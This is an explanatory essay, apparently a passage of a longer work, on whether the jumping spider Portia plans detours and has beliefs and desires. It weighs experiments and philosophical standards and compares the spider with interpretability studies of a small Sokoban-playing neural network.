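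Behaviour can be directed at something without any representation of it. In *Small Brains, Smart Behavior*, a chapter of *Beyond the Brain*, Barrett describes a robot that Barbara Webb built to imitate a female cricket looking for a mate. When the sound at one of its two microphones reached a threshold, the motor on that side stopped, which turned the robot towards the sound. With two speakers playing cricket song, it went to the louder one, although nothing inside it compared the songs. But the robot was steering by a sound that was still playing. *Portia* went to the correct walkway after the experimenters had emptied the boxes, so it needed more than a response to something still present.

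The best evidence that *Portia* represents absent prey comes from tests that changed the prey while it was hidden. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a representation. Cross and colleagues mean something that the animal uses to stand in for something else. But when Cross and Jackson treat reliance on representation as the threshold of genuine cognition, they also cite the philosopher Tyler Burge, whose standard is higher. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that a representation must be able to be correct or incorrect, so carrying information is not enough. The rings of a tree, for example, carry information about its age, but the tree is not mistaken if a ring is missing.

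By this standard, the spider in the shutter experiment had a representation if it took the first lure to still be there, because swapping the lures would then have made it wrong. If the first lure had only primed the spider to attack that kind of prey, the spider was not wrong about anything, and the result would fit the definition that Cross and colleagues use but perhaps not Burge's.

Burge's standard also supports the case for planning less than the citation suggests. Schwarz explains in *Review of Tyler Burge* that, for Burge, the most basic representations occur in perception, when an animal attributes properties to objects around it. A jumping spider that sees a fly as being a certain distance away might meet this standard even if it has not remembered or planned anything.

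The causeway test is the best evidence that the representation works as a goal. The prey was the same in every trial with prey, but most spiders went straight ahead when there was a causeway and took the walkway when there was none. This is what we would expect of a spider that keeps the same goal and chooses how to reach it. But a goal represents an outcome, and a spider that has picked a walkway may remember only a place, not the prey.

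The claim about belief and desire is harder to test because neither state can explain behaviour without the other, as Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior*. When there was no causeway, 12 spiders that had seen prey left by the exit wall. They may not have wanted the prey, or they may have wanted it but not known how to reach it.

Cross and Jackson's design helps here because they varied both what was in the box and whether there was a direct path. With prey in the box, removing the causeway raised the share of spiders that chose the walkway from 16% to 53%. With leaves in the box, the share was zero either way. This is the pattern we should see if spiders take the walkway because they want the prey and see no shorter way to it. (Cross and Jackson's statistical model found no significant interaction between the two factors, but that kind of model estimates an interaction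 poorly when a choice never occurs in two of the four groups.)

But a single inherited rule, such as "if there is prey ahead and water in the way, look for a path at the side", could produce the same pattern. The rule contains conditions about prey and the path, but neither is a separate state that the spider could use for anything else. If the spider had beliefs and desires, it should be able to use a belief about where a walkway goes for other purposes, and to combine a desire for prey with other beliefs.

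### The case for a Popperian creature

Cross and colleagues do not claim outright that *Portia* has beliefs and desires. They argue that it is a Popperian creature, mainly by eliminating the alternatives. For the detour experiments, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The spiders chose the correct path far more often than the incorrect one, by 251 to 15.
2. Each spider had a single trial and no experience of the apparatus, so it had not learned the answer, as a Skinnerian creature would.
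3. The experimenters set the correct path at random, so the spider had not inherited the answer, as a Darwinian creature would.
4. The prey was gone by the time the spider chose a path, so the spider must have relied on an internal representation of what it had seen.
5. An animal that works out a solution from a representation before it acts is a Popperian creature.

The first four steps hold up well, provided that "representation" can mean something as simple as a memory of a pole. Whether the last step holds up depends on what "Popperian" means. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that we can let our hypotheses die in our stead. A Popperian animal in this sense considers an action, predicts that it would fail, and rejects it without trying it. Cross and colleagues often use the term more loosely, for animals that find solutions by internal processing instead of trying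 them out physically.

*Portia* fits the looser description. To show that it also fits the stricter one, experimenters would need evidence that a spider considered the wrong path and rejected it because of where it led.

The difference is like that between two ways of solving a children's puzzle in which three anglers' lines are tangled and only one leads to a fish. A child can follow each angler's line in turn, ruling out those that lead nowhere, or follow the line back from the fish. Both methods identify the right angler before the child commits to an answer, but only the first involves trying an option that fails. A spider that scans outwards from the lure is using something like the second method. Tarsitano and Andrew's spiders looked at both routes when one had a gap, so they may have rejected the broken one, but simple scanning rules could also have moved their gaze away from it.

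The elimination also works only if the categories cover every possibility and do not overlap. Cross and colleagues say that the scheme is a simplification, that real animals blur its boundaries, and that each type is better thought of as a continuum. An inherited procedure that works out a fresh answer from each scene sits somewhere between Darwinian and Popperian. Cross and colleagues would not object to this description, since they regard the capacity as innate, but how much the innate procedure does remains in dispute.

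Bennett (1990) argues in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that "one-shot deals are uninterpretable", because we need to know how an animal responds to a whole class of inputs before we can say what it thinks. This suggests another difficulty for *Portia*, because experimenters use only one choice per spider to keep the spiders from learning. They can get responses to a class of inputs only by pooling the choices of different spiders. The total of 251 correct choices to 15 incorrect ones could mean that every spider had a 94% chance of choosing correctly, or that 236 spiders knew the way and 30 guessed, half of them correctly.

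Experimenters could test each spider on several layouts and end every trial at the spider's first choice. Cross and Jackson came close to this in 2019, when they removed spiders before the spiders could touch the prey. The spider would get no food for choosing correctly, so it would have little chance to learn which choices work.

### Whether the spider responds to what its actions cause

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter standard than Cross and colleagues use. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the animal acts because it believes the action will cause a certain outcome and because it wants that outcome. If the action stops causing the outcome, or the outcome loses its value, an animal that has learned this should act differently.

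Heyes and Dickinson (1995) explain in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, a reply to critics, why well-adapted behaviour does not meet this standard. Evolution fits behaviour to an animal's normal surroundings, so the behaviour will look rational there whatever produces it. To find out whether the animal itself is acting rationally, experimenters have to put it in a situation where the normal connection between action and outcome no longer holds.

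They give the example of a pigeon that pecks at a small visual signal because food has always followed the signal. Experimenters then withhold the food whenever the bird pecks. The pecking dies away, which brings the food back, and the bird starts to peck again. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, it would have had no reason to start again, since the food had come only when it did not peck.

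Four experiments with *Portia* changed what an action would bring about.

| Experiment | What the experimenters varied | What the spiders did |
|---|---|---|
| Web signals | Which signal the experimenters rewarded | Tended to repeat the rewarded signal |
| Island in a tray of water | Whether leaping or swimming worked | Usually repeated a success and switched after a failure |
| Detour with a gap | Which route reached the lure | Looked at both routes and chose the complete one |
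| Still web between two shaking webs | Whether their own web was shaking | Advanced although it was still |

The signalling and escape experiments show that consequences affect what *Portia* does next. This is necessary but not sufficient to meet Heyes and Dickinson's standard, because a reward can strengthen a habit without the animal representing the habit's outcome. Butterfill notes in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that response behaviour, which associations can explain, may include actions that an animal learned because they were rewarded.

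A test more like the one with the pigeon would use a lure that approached only while *Portia* kept still. A spider that plucked the silk to bring prey closer should give up plucking. If it repeatedly stopped, saw the lure approach and began to pluck again, its signalling would look more like the pigeon's pecking.

The detour with a gap is better evidence of something like a belief, because the spiders had not taken either route before, so rewards could not have made choosing one a habit. But they may have been responding to the amount of unbroken edge rather than to the connection itself.

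The shaking-web experiment suggests the opposite. Barrett describes how experimenters placed a *P. fimbriata* and a prey spider on a still web between two webs that they shook. The *Portia* could see the shaking and began its smokescreen behaviour, moving as it would if wind were shaking its web. But its own web was still, so the prey could feel it coming and left. The *Portia* caught far less prey than usual.

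Barrett takes this to confirm that the smokescreen is a hunting tactic, because the tactic helps only when the web really shakes. By Heyes and Dickinson's standard, it is evidence against a belief, because the sight of shaking set off the behaviour when the shaking could not hide the spider. The *Portia* may have mistakenly believed that its own web was moving, but it was standing on the silk and could presumably feel that the web was still. Repeated trials would help settle this. If the spider advances because it believes the shaking hides it, it should stop doing so once several prey have fled.

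Barrett also reports that *Portia* does not use the smokescreen in a web without a prey spider. The behaviour is therefore directed at prey and depends on circumstances, but the spider seems not to check whether it will work. So the use of different tactics in different situations is weak evidence of belief, and good evidence that *Portia* uses beliefs to choose routes would not show that beliefs guide everything else it does when it hunts.

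### Changing what the prey is worth

Experimenters usually test for desire with outcome devaluation, in which they make an outcome less valuable after the animal has learned how to get it. For example, a rat might learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenters let it eat its fill of one food, then give it the lever and the chain but no food. If the rat neglects the action that used to bring the food it has had enough of, it must know which action brings which food and combine this with what it wants now. The experimenters withhold food during the test because the rat could otherwise learn from eating it that the action was no longer worthwhile.

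None of the detour experiments discussed so far did this. In 2019, Cross and Jackson kept every spider without food for seven days before its trial. After each successful trial they gave the spider live prey, and every spider made a kill within an hour. These steps kept the desire for prey high and constant. That suits a test of route choice, but it doesn't show what happens when the desire changes.

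Comparing prey with leaves varies the value of what is in the box, but the spider could see the difference from the tower. In an outcome devaluation test, the value must change after the animal knows how to reach the outcome.

A version for *Portia* could use two walkways, each leading to a box with a different kind of prey. After the spider had inspected both from the tower, the experimenter would block its view, give it a bitter-tasting specimen of one kind to bite, empty the boxes and let it choose a walkway. A spider that had settled on a walkway before the bite should still take it. A spider that remembered where both walkways led, and now wanted the bitter-tasting kind less, should avoid the walkway to that kind. Half of the spiders would taste one kind and half the other, so that a general reluctance to hunt after a bad meal would affect both groups equally.

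A positive result would be the best evidence so far that *Portia* has something like a desire, separate from its knowledge of the route. A negative result would be much less informative, because the spider might have forgotten the layout during the interruption or learned only the route to the prey it preferred.

Heyes and Dickinson also draw a caution from experiments by Dickinson and Dawson, in which rats were switched from being hungry to being thirsty. The rats changed how hard they worked for sugar solution only if they had already consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty, and so had learned what each was worth to them in that state. *Portia* might similarly need to taste a kind of prey more than once, or in a particular condition, before the prey's value to it changed.

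### Belief as successful prediction

Dennett, whose four creatures Cross and colleagues borrow, has a view of belief that makes it much easier for a spider to qualify. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, discusses him and the ethologist Donald Griffin as influential advocates of describing animals in terms of beliefs and desires. In Dennett's method, the intentional stance, we treat the animal as rational, work out what it ought to believe given what it can perceive and what it ought to want given its needs, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, if this method predicts the animal's behaviour reliably over a wide range of cases, the animal has beliefs and desires. It does not also need a particular kind of brain state.

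We can apply the intentional stance to the causeway experiment. A rational spider that wanted the prey would go straight ahead when there was a causeway and take the walkway when there was not. This correctly predicts 87 of the 120 choices between the two routes, somewhat better than the 71 predicted by the simpler assumption that a spider always heads straight for the prey. The intentional stance poorly predicts what the spiders did after choosing, since most of those that chose the walkway did not finish it within the time and rules of the trial.

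The same 87 choices also fit a rule that the spider goes straight ahead if the way is dry and to the side if it is wet. Dennett could reply that we would need a new rule for every apparatus, whereas the assumption that the spider wants prey and knows where the paths lead works for the rods, the two walkways and the causeway. This is a real advantage, although Dennett's stance would have misled us about the smokescreen on a still web.

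Human infants seem to use a simple form of this method. Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, describes an experiment by Gergely and colleagues in which twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it moved in a straight line, as if they had expected it to take the shorter path. The causeway test has almost the same form, and *Portia* did what the infants seemed to expect of the circle, since far fewer spiders took the detour when the direct path was open.

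A circle on a screen can meet this expectation without having any goals, so meeting it briefly is not enough. Dennett would presumably say that a believer has to keep meeting it, and that the circle does so only in one short film. People naturally describe even the movements of sunflowers in terms of wanting, and Heyes and Dickinson think that talk of real beliefs will not be credible until someone can say when it would be wrong. On their view, *Portia* could behave just as a believer would in every natural hunt and still have no beliefs.

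Heyes and Dickinson could therefore agree with Dennett on every existing result and still disagree with him about whether *Portia* believes anything. For Heyes and Dickinson, a devaluation test would bear directly on whether the spider has the right inner states. For Dennett, it would test a new prediction made from the intentional stance.

### Philosophers on spiders

Spiders entered the philosophy of action as an example of an animal too simple to have intentions. In 1978 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a spider moving its legs is different from its legs being moved by something else. He thought the same contrast exists in humans. He argued that intention cannot be what makes the difference in either case, because it is one of the "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders and their ilk".

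In his teaching slides *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill uses *Portia* to challenge the premise that spiders have no intentions. He quotes a 2019 paper in which Buehler says spiders very likely lack intentions that involve concepts, though Buehler thinks many animals without them can flexibly control what they do. Butterfill compares these statements with experiments by Jackson and his collaborators. He denies that *Portia*'s special approach to spitting spiders is evidence of planning, and turns to the two-pole test, in which the spider has to find the right route in an unfamiliar layout.

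Butterfill says that "intention" can mean either a part of a plan or a representation that somehow guides an action. *Portia* very probably has intentions in the second sense, because something it retained from the tower guides it to a pole. Whether it has them in the first sense depends on how much planning goes into the choice. Frankfurt's argument could hold either way, because it could use a different animal, which is one option Butterfill lists. A simpler animal that moves its own legs but shows no sign of planning would serve the argument just as well.

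Steward holds that even a simple agent must be able to move its body, have some form of subjective point of view, and be in at least basic states such as wanting, trying and perceiving. It must also settle for itself how its body moves, which for her means that earlier events do not determine the movement. None of this requires beliefs. She argues that we can say a cockerel saw a dog and wanted shade without crediting it with an attitude towards a proposition (something that can be true or false).

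Steward does not discuss *Portia* in *Animal Agency*, but a review in *Philosophy Now* reports that she does in a later work. There she concludes that the simplest explanation of its devious hunting is that it is an agent, and that the future was open until *Portia* settled it. The hunting experiments support part of this, since they make it reasonable to say that *Portia* perceives prey and tries to reach it. They don't test whether its movements were open until it made them. The fact that individual spiders are hard to predict doesn't show this either, because random noise in their brains would also make them hard to predict.

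She says that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, is not an agent, though it looks like one until we learn that a few simple equations govern its swimming. If a few scanning rules turned out to govern *Portia*'s detours as closely, the same reasoning would count against treating its choice of route as the act of an agent. The known rules govern detours far less closely, because they do not predict when a spider will stop looking, whether it will set off, or where it will give up.

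### A skill that serves only hunting

A sceptic can accept every result so far and still deny that *Portia* has beliefs or desires. In each of the main route experiments, the spider chose a way to reach prey. Seeing prey might put it into a single state that both marks a pole and sends the spider there. Such a state would function as a belief and a desire together, but the spider could not use the information for any other purpose, or use anything else it knew to pursue the prey. Natural selection could have produced this state for that one task. Cross and colleagues themselves cite reasons to expect that very small brains will rely more than large ones on abilities specialised for particular tasks.

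The best evidence against such a narrow skill is the island experiment, in which *Portia* used trial and error to solve an escape problem that had nothing to do with prey. This shows that *Portia* can learn by trial and error outside hunting, but not that it can use what it learns about a route for other purposes, because there was no route to find. It is more relevant that *P. fimbriata* preferred short, easy paths when escaping from stress, and that Hill's *Phidippus* took detours to reach a mate or a place to moult. These findings suggest that jumping spiders can find routes for several purposes, but they could still use a separate procedure for each.

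In *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons*, the philosopher Susan Hurley (2003) argues that animals can act for reasons even if those reasons apply only in a particular context. She describes such animals as occupying "islands of practical rationality". The animal does not have to be able to combine every piece of information with every other, but its reasons must depend on one another to some extent, and it must be able to make mistakes.

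*Portia* meets her conditions fairly well. In the causeway test, a spider's response to the walkway depended jointly on whether it had seen prey and whether there was another path. The spiders that quit at the top of the wrong pole in 1997 seem to have made a mistake and responded to it before seeing the empty dish. If so, hunting could be an island where *Portia* has reasons for what it does, even if it can't use them elsewhere.

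Cross and colleagues suggest looking for general ability by checking whether the same individuals do well at different tasks, such as planning detours, solving new problems and paying selective attention. They cite a study of 56 mice in which performance was correlated across five learning tasks, with a single factor accounting for 38% of the variation. A similar pattern in *Portia* could reflect general ability, but healthier or hungrier spiders might also do better at everything. The pattern would also not show that a spider can use one piece of knowledge for two different purposes.

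A more direct test would put prey at the end of one walkway and a shelter at the end of the other. Each spider would inspect both from the tower. Once the spiders had come down and could no longer see where either walkway led, the experimenters would frighten half of them. Fright changes what a spider needs faster than a meal does, so the spider would have less time to forget the layout. If calm spiders went to the prey and frightened ones to the shelter, they would have remembered both routes and chosen between them according to their current needs, which a single attraction to one pole could not explain.

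## Planning with few neurons or few parameters

A spider choosing between a walkway to prey and one to shelter would have to work out two routes and remember both. Whether its brain could do this depends on how many neurons it has and how much computation each route takes.

### The salticid brain

Neurons stop working below a certain size, which limits how many a small animal can have. Cross and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had counted the neurons in a salticid's brain, and that estimates for much larger spiders were only in the tens of thousands. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons, and a single one can have tens of thousands of connections, about as many as a spider's brain has neurons.

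According to *A spider in motion*, a locust's brain has almost 4 times as many neurons as that of the wandering spider *Cupiennius*, and a honeybee's has 10 times as many as the spider's. However, the sense organs of *Cupiennius* contain far more cells than its central nervous system, and they process some of the information before it reaches the brain.

The size of a spider's brain is a poor guide to the number of neurons in it. *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains* compares spiderlings and adult females of the orb-weaver *Leucauge mariana*. A spiderling's brain has about 4% of the volume of an adult's, but its neurons are also smaller. The layer that contains the cell bodies is about 20 times larger in the adult, and each cell body is about 18 times larger, so the two brains may have similar numbers of neurons.

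The same measurements give a rough upper limit of about 123,000 cell bodies in the spiderling and 137,000 in the adult, assuming that cell bodies fill the whole layer without gaps. The true numbers must be lower, which is consistent with estimates in the tens of thousands. If salticids develop in the same way, the young *P. africana* in the causeway and number experiments may have had about as many neurons as adults.

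Much of a salticid's brain deals with vision. *Sensory Enrichment and Deprivation During Development* describes large visual neuropils (regions where neurons connect) at the front of the brain in the jumping spider *Marpissa muscosa*. Signals from the principal eyes go through two of these in sequence. The secondary eyes have three neuropils of their own for the first stage and two for the second. The mushroom bodies, which are important for learning in insects, are near these visual neuropils.

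The arcuate body, a crescent-shaped neuropil, lies across the back of the brain, as *The allometry of the arcuate body in the postembryonic development* explains. Some anatomists think it helps coordinate the legs. But *Anatomy of the Nervous System in Chelifer cancroides*, a study of a pseudoscorpion, notes that this idea comes mainly from work on insects and crustaceans.

Anatomists may also have missed some brain regions. *A three-dimensional immunofluorescence atlas of the brain of the hackled-orb weaver spider* shows detailed structures in a part of the brain that earlier work often treated as one undivided mass. It is unclear whether other spiders have the same structures.

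A spider might not need a special region to remember a route. Earl argues, mostly from research on humans, that the brain stores short-term memories in the strengths of connections between neurons, in the areas that process the relevant sensory information. Honeybees also seem to keep visual working memory in early visual areas. If spiders do the same, *Portia*'s memory of a pole could be in the regions that first analysed the sight of it.

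### Trading time for brain size

A small brain can save neurons by giving each part a narrow job. De Agrò and colleagues painted over some of the eyes of 179 jumping spiders, held each spider above a floating ball and showed it two clouds of dots. One moved like the joints of a walking animal, and the other moved randomly. The spiders could tell the clouds apart only when the pair of secondary eyes beside the principal eyes was uncovered. Vertebrates make this distinction in late visual areas of a much larger brain. De Agrò and colleagues suggest that dividing the work between pairs of eyes may help jumping spiders cope with limited brain resources.

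One hypothesis is that *Portia* also saves neurons by using one circuit many times, which takes longer. Its principal eyes see about 5 degrees at a time, so a full horizontal band around the spider takes about 72 views. Analysing the whole band at once in the same detail would require about 72 copies of the circuits that analyse one view, whereas a spider that turns can reuse a single copy for each view.

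However, an animal that sees a scene in pieces has to remember something from each piece when it looks at the next. Storing all 72 views could use up the neurons it had saved. Following a rod by eye avoids this problem, because the spider needs to know only where it is looking and which way it is going.

*Portia*'s long inspections fit this hypothesis, but they may have other explanations. For example, a spider that moves slowly may be harder for its prey to notice. In the four-route experiment, *Marpissa marina* scanned for a long time but did not make especially good choices. A direct test would cover the scene after one, two, four or eight minutes. If *Portia* needs time to process the scene piece by piece, its accuracy should improve with longer viewing, and routes with more parts should take longer to process.

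### Searching the 1997 apparatus

The two-rod task needs very little computation once the spider has identified the parts of the scene. Tarsitano and Jackson numbered seven points along each rod, from the foot of the first pole (point 1) through the five bends (points 2 to 6) to the dish (point 7). With the starting platform, this gives a graph of 15 points:

$$\text{platform} - A_1 - A_2 - A_3 - A_4 - A_5 - A_6 - A_7\ (\text{lure})$$

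$$\text{platform} - B_1 - B_2 - B_3 - B_4 - B_5 - B_6 - B_7\ (\text{empty dish})$$

A backward search could work like this:

1. Start at the dish with the lure.
2. Move to the next point along the rod, without turning back.
3. If this point is on the ground, choose the pole there. Otherwise, repeat step 2.

The search takes six moves, from $A_7$ to $A_1$, and requires storing two items at a time, the current point and the previous one. The result, which of the two poles to climb, is one bit. A spider that searched with its gaze might not have to store either point, because its eyes would already be pointing at the current one and moving away from the previous one.

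Searching forward from the ground can take just as few moves. If the spider follows rod A for six moves and finds an empty dish, it can choose rod B by elimination. If it has to check that rod B leads to the lure, it needs 12 moves when it starts with the wrong rod, and nine on average.

A network of 14 simple units could also do the backward search. Each unit would stand for one numbered point and pass activity to its neighbours on the same rod. If activity started at $A_7$, it would reach $A_1$ after six steps and never reach $B_1$.

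So a shortage of neurons is not a good reason to think that *Portia* cannot work out which rod leads to its prey. But this calculation assumes that the graph is already built. The spider must first pick out the rods from the background and see which parts connect, which probably takes much more of its brain than the search. The 14 units are also wired for one apparatus, whereas *Portia* can deal with layouts it has never seen.

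### How branches raise the cost

Suppose instead that every path divides in two at each junction, and the prey is ten junctions away. A search that explores every path to this depth examines $2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{10} = 2{,}046$ points. If the paths also divide in two when followed backwards from the prey, two searches that start at opposite ends and meet in the middle each go only five junctions deep, and together they examine 124 points.

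Planning a route through a single plant is easier, because its branches divide on the way up but only one path leads down from any twig to the main stem. A spider that works back from its prey needs to pass only ten junctions and never has to choose between branches. *Portia labiata* scans outwards from the lure, which is the direction that avoids these choices in a single plant. In a forest, however, vines and neighbouring plants touch, so the way back from the prey can fork too.

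Branching also affects how much the spider has to store. A search that extends every path at once must store 1,024 endpoints by the tenth junction. A search that follows one path to its end and then returns to the last untried fork must store only about ten forks, though it may have to examine just as many points. The second search saves memory by taking longer, as the time-for-size hypothesis proposes for the spider.

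Remembering the turn at each of the ten junctions would take ten bits, instead of the one bit for the two-rod apparatus.

### A small network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have found planning in small artificial networks that nobody designed to plan. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

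Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, called DRC, in 2019. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. It is also model-free, which means that its designers do not give it a model of how the world responds to actions (Geffner's transition function $f$).

Guez and colleagues argued that the network planned, partly because it played well and solved more puzzles with extra computing time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out that something other than planning, such as a complicated set of learned rules of thumb, could produce this behaviour. The same doubt applies to *Portia*'s success on the walkways.

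Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its input was a 10-by-10 board with walls around the edge. It lost 0.1 points for each step, and gained 1 point for placing a box on a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle. The network has three layers, each with 32 values (channels) for every square. It runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries information over to the next move.

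Parameters are more like the strengths of connections than like neurons. The network's three layers have 9,600 channel values in total, which is closer to the sort of number one might compare with a spider's neurons. (It also has as many values again in a second internal memory.)

But these figures understate how many connections a brain would need, because the network uses the same connection strengths on every square. Each layer calculates four sets of 32 values from a 3-by-3 patch of 96 input channels, which takes about 110,600 parameters. A brain that did this for all 100 squares at once would need separate connections for each square, or about 33 million for the three layers. A brain of 50,000 neurons would need more than 600 connections per neuron. A spider might avoid needing many of these connections by turning its eyes, so that the same circuits process each part of the scene.

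### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would leave it and which way the box would go.

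The smallest probes had only 160 parameters and used the network's activity for one square at a time. They did much better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

A probe can detect information that the network does not use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity. They built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

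| Layer changed | Player's route | Random patterns | Box's route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the patterns help determine the route. However, Bush and colleagues made these puzzles for this test, and they produced the 200 of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 basic designs.

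Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar patterns on hard, standard puzzles. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Changing the corresponding activity moved a box in the chosen direction 49% of the time. This rose to 82% when they counted success in any alternative direction that did not leave the box obviously stuck. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

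### Extra time to think

Experimenters can give a network thinking time by showing it the same board repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chooses. Bush and colleagues gave their network five such steps, and over those steps the probes became better at predicting what it would later do. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

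In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, giving the network six thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In puzzles that it could solve only with these extra steps, the network without them put its first box on a target about four steps too early. More than 16 thinking steps made the network slightly worse.

The network had also learned to use extra moves to gain time for planning. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lost it points. Most of these circles came early in a puzzle, and its plan improved faster during them than at comparable times. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these networks replaced much of the circling with standing still.

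A *Portia* that spends several minutes on a tower may need all of that time just to look, because it sees the scene in pieces. Its time there may therefore not be comparable to the network's extra time. The network sees the whole board at every step, so it can use extra time only for computation.

### How the network finds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the connections that build the plan. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels represent future movement. For example, a high value on one square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

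The network starts pieces of path at the boxes and the targets and extends them a few squares at a time until they meet. This is a search from both ends, which took less computation in the example with ten junctions. The connections that extend a path encode where a box would end up after each move, so training has produced part of Geffner's $f$. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which can spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can replace it. If two paths remain, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

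Much like a strict Popperian creature, the network represents a path, detects that an obstacle blocks it, and drops the path before moving the box. *Portia* may do something similar when it stops looking at a route with a gap, but nobody has observed the corresponding activity in its brain.

The network also tends to select shorter paths without measuring them, because a shorter path usually connects first. The scanning procedure described earlier would favour the longer path. An experimenter could therefore learn something about *Portia*'s method by placing equally attractive prey at the ends of two complete routes of different lengths.

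Researchers needed this level of detail even to establish whether the network compares plans. The 2024 study found no good evidence that the network held several plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found two equally good paths active at the same time and identified the connections that selected between them. When they removed those connections, both paths stayed active. They found the same types of connection in four other networks they trained separately.

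### When a prediction is not a plan

Work on other networks shows why a successful probe is not enough to establish planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets two conditions for planning in a language model, a network that writes text piece by piece. The feature representing a planned word must help cause the model to write it, and the model must prepare a context in which the word fits. In one example, a children's story includes a "small, curious fox", and probes can partly predict the animal from the model's activity before the sentence begins. But many animals can be small and curious, so the model may not have written those words to prepare for "fox".

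*Portia*'s first move on a reversed route comes closer to meeting the second condition, since walking away from the prey is useful only because of where the route leads later. Researchers have not been able to test the first condition in the spider, because they would have to change its internal plan.

Failing to find a plan also doesn't prove that there isn't one. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that a family of methods for examining small language models worked for factual recall but failed for planning. If researchers recorded from a few neurons in *Portia* and found no sign of a route, they might likewise have used the wrong method.

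*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists features of planning in reinforcement-learning agents that closely match Bush and colleagues' findings. They include predicting several steps ahead, revising an inferior route, extending paths from both ends, and developing several partial plans in parallel. These features are useful to look for, but a spider that examined one route at a time would lack some of them and could still meet the definition of planning used for *Portia* here.

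### How far the comparison goes

The Sokoban network shows that a small system can plan without a built-in planner. *Portia* may still get the right answer without planning, as other small systems can. The table compares the tests researchers can run on the network and the spider.

| Test | Sokoban network | *Portia* |
|---|---|---|
| Change the scene | Yes | Yes, by moving the lure or cutting a route |
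| Read the next moves from internal activity | Yes, many steps ahead | No equivalent yet |
| Change internal activity to change the route | Yes | No equivalent yet |
| Erase stored information about the route | Yes | No equivalent yet |
| Add time without new information | Yes | Possible, by blocking the view |

Recording from a jumping spider's brain is difficult. According to *Researchers record sight neurons in jumping spider brain* (2014), scientists had tried for half a century before a team recorded visual neurons in *Phidippus audax*, whose brain is about the size of a poppy seed. The fluid in a spider's body is under pressure, and spiders did not tolerate earlier methods. The team made a tiny hole that sealed itself around a hair-thin electrode.

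A probe for *Portia* would also need many trials. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 3,000 games by the same network, which can start every puzzle with the same parameters and no memory of the last one. The main route experiments use each spider only once. A spider that repeated the task 3,000 times would have many chances to learn, and it would not stay hungry for that long.

The network and the spider also acquired their abilities differently. Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million steps on puzzles like those in the tests. *Portia* had no practice on the apparatus, and its ability to find routes evolved in vegetation, not on bent rods. The network's training is therefore more like the spider's evolution and earlier life combined than like the spider's few minutes on the tower. Training on Sokoban also directly rewards looking ahead, because a bad push can make the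 puzzle unsolvable. *Portia*'s ancestors needed to catch prey, but methods simpler than looking ahead might often have been enough.

The network only has to choose among four moves, and it always sees its targets. *Portia* has to climb down a tower, find its footing and remember something after the prey has disappeared. It also has to build webs, find mates and avoid predators with the same few neurons. The network that Bush and colleagues studied most closely plays only Sokoban, though they also found signs of planning in a separate agent that plays a simple version of Pac-Man.

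Extra thinking time would be the easiest of the missing tests to try with *Portia*. After a fixed period of looking, experimenters could block the spider's view, release some spiders at once and hold others on the tower for another five minutes. If the delayed spiders chose the correct pole more often, they must have continued working out the route without seeing it, which scanning alone could not explain. If they did no better, they might have finished working out the route while looking, or begun to forget it while they waited.
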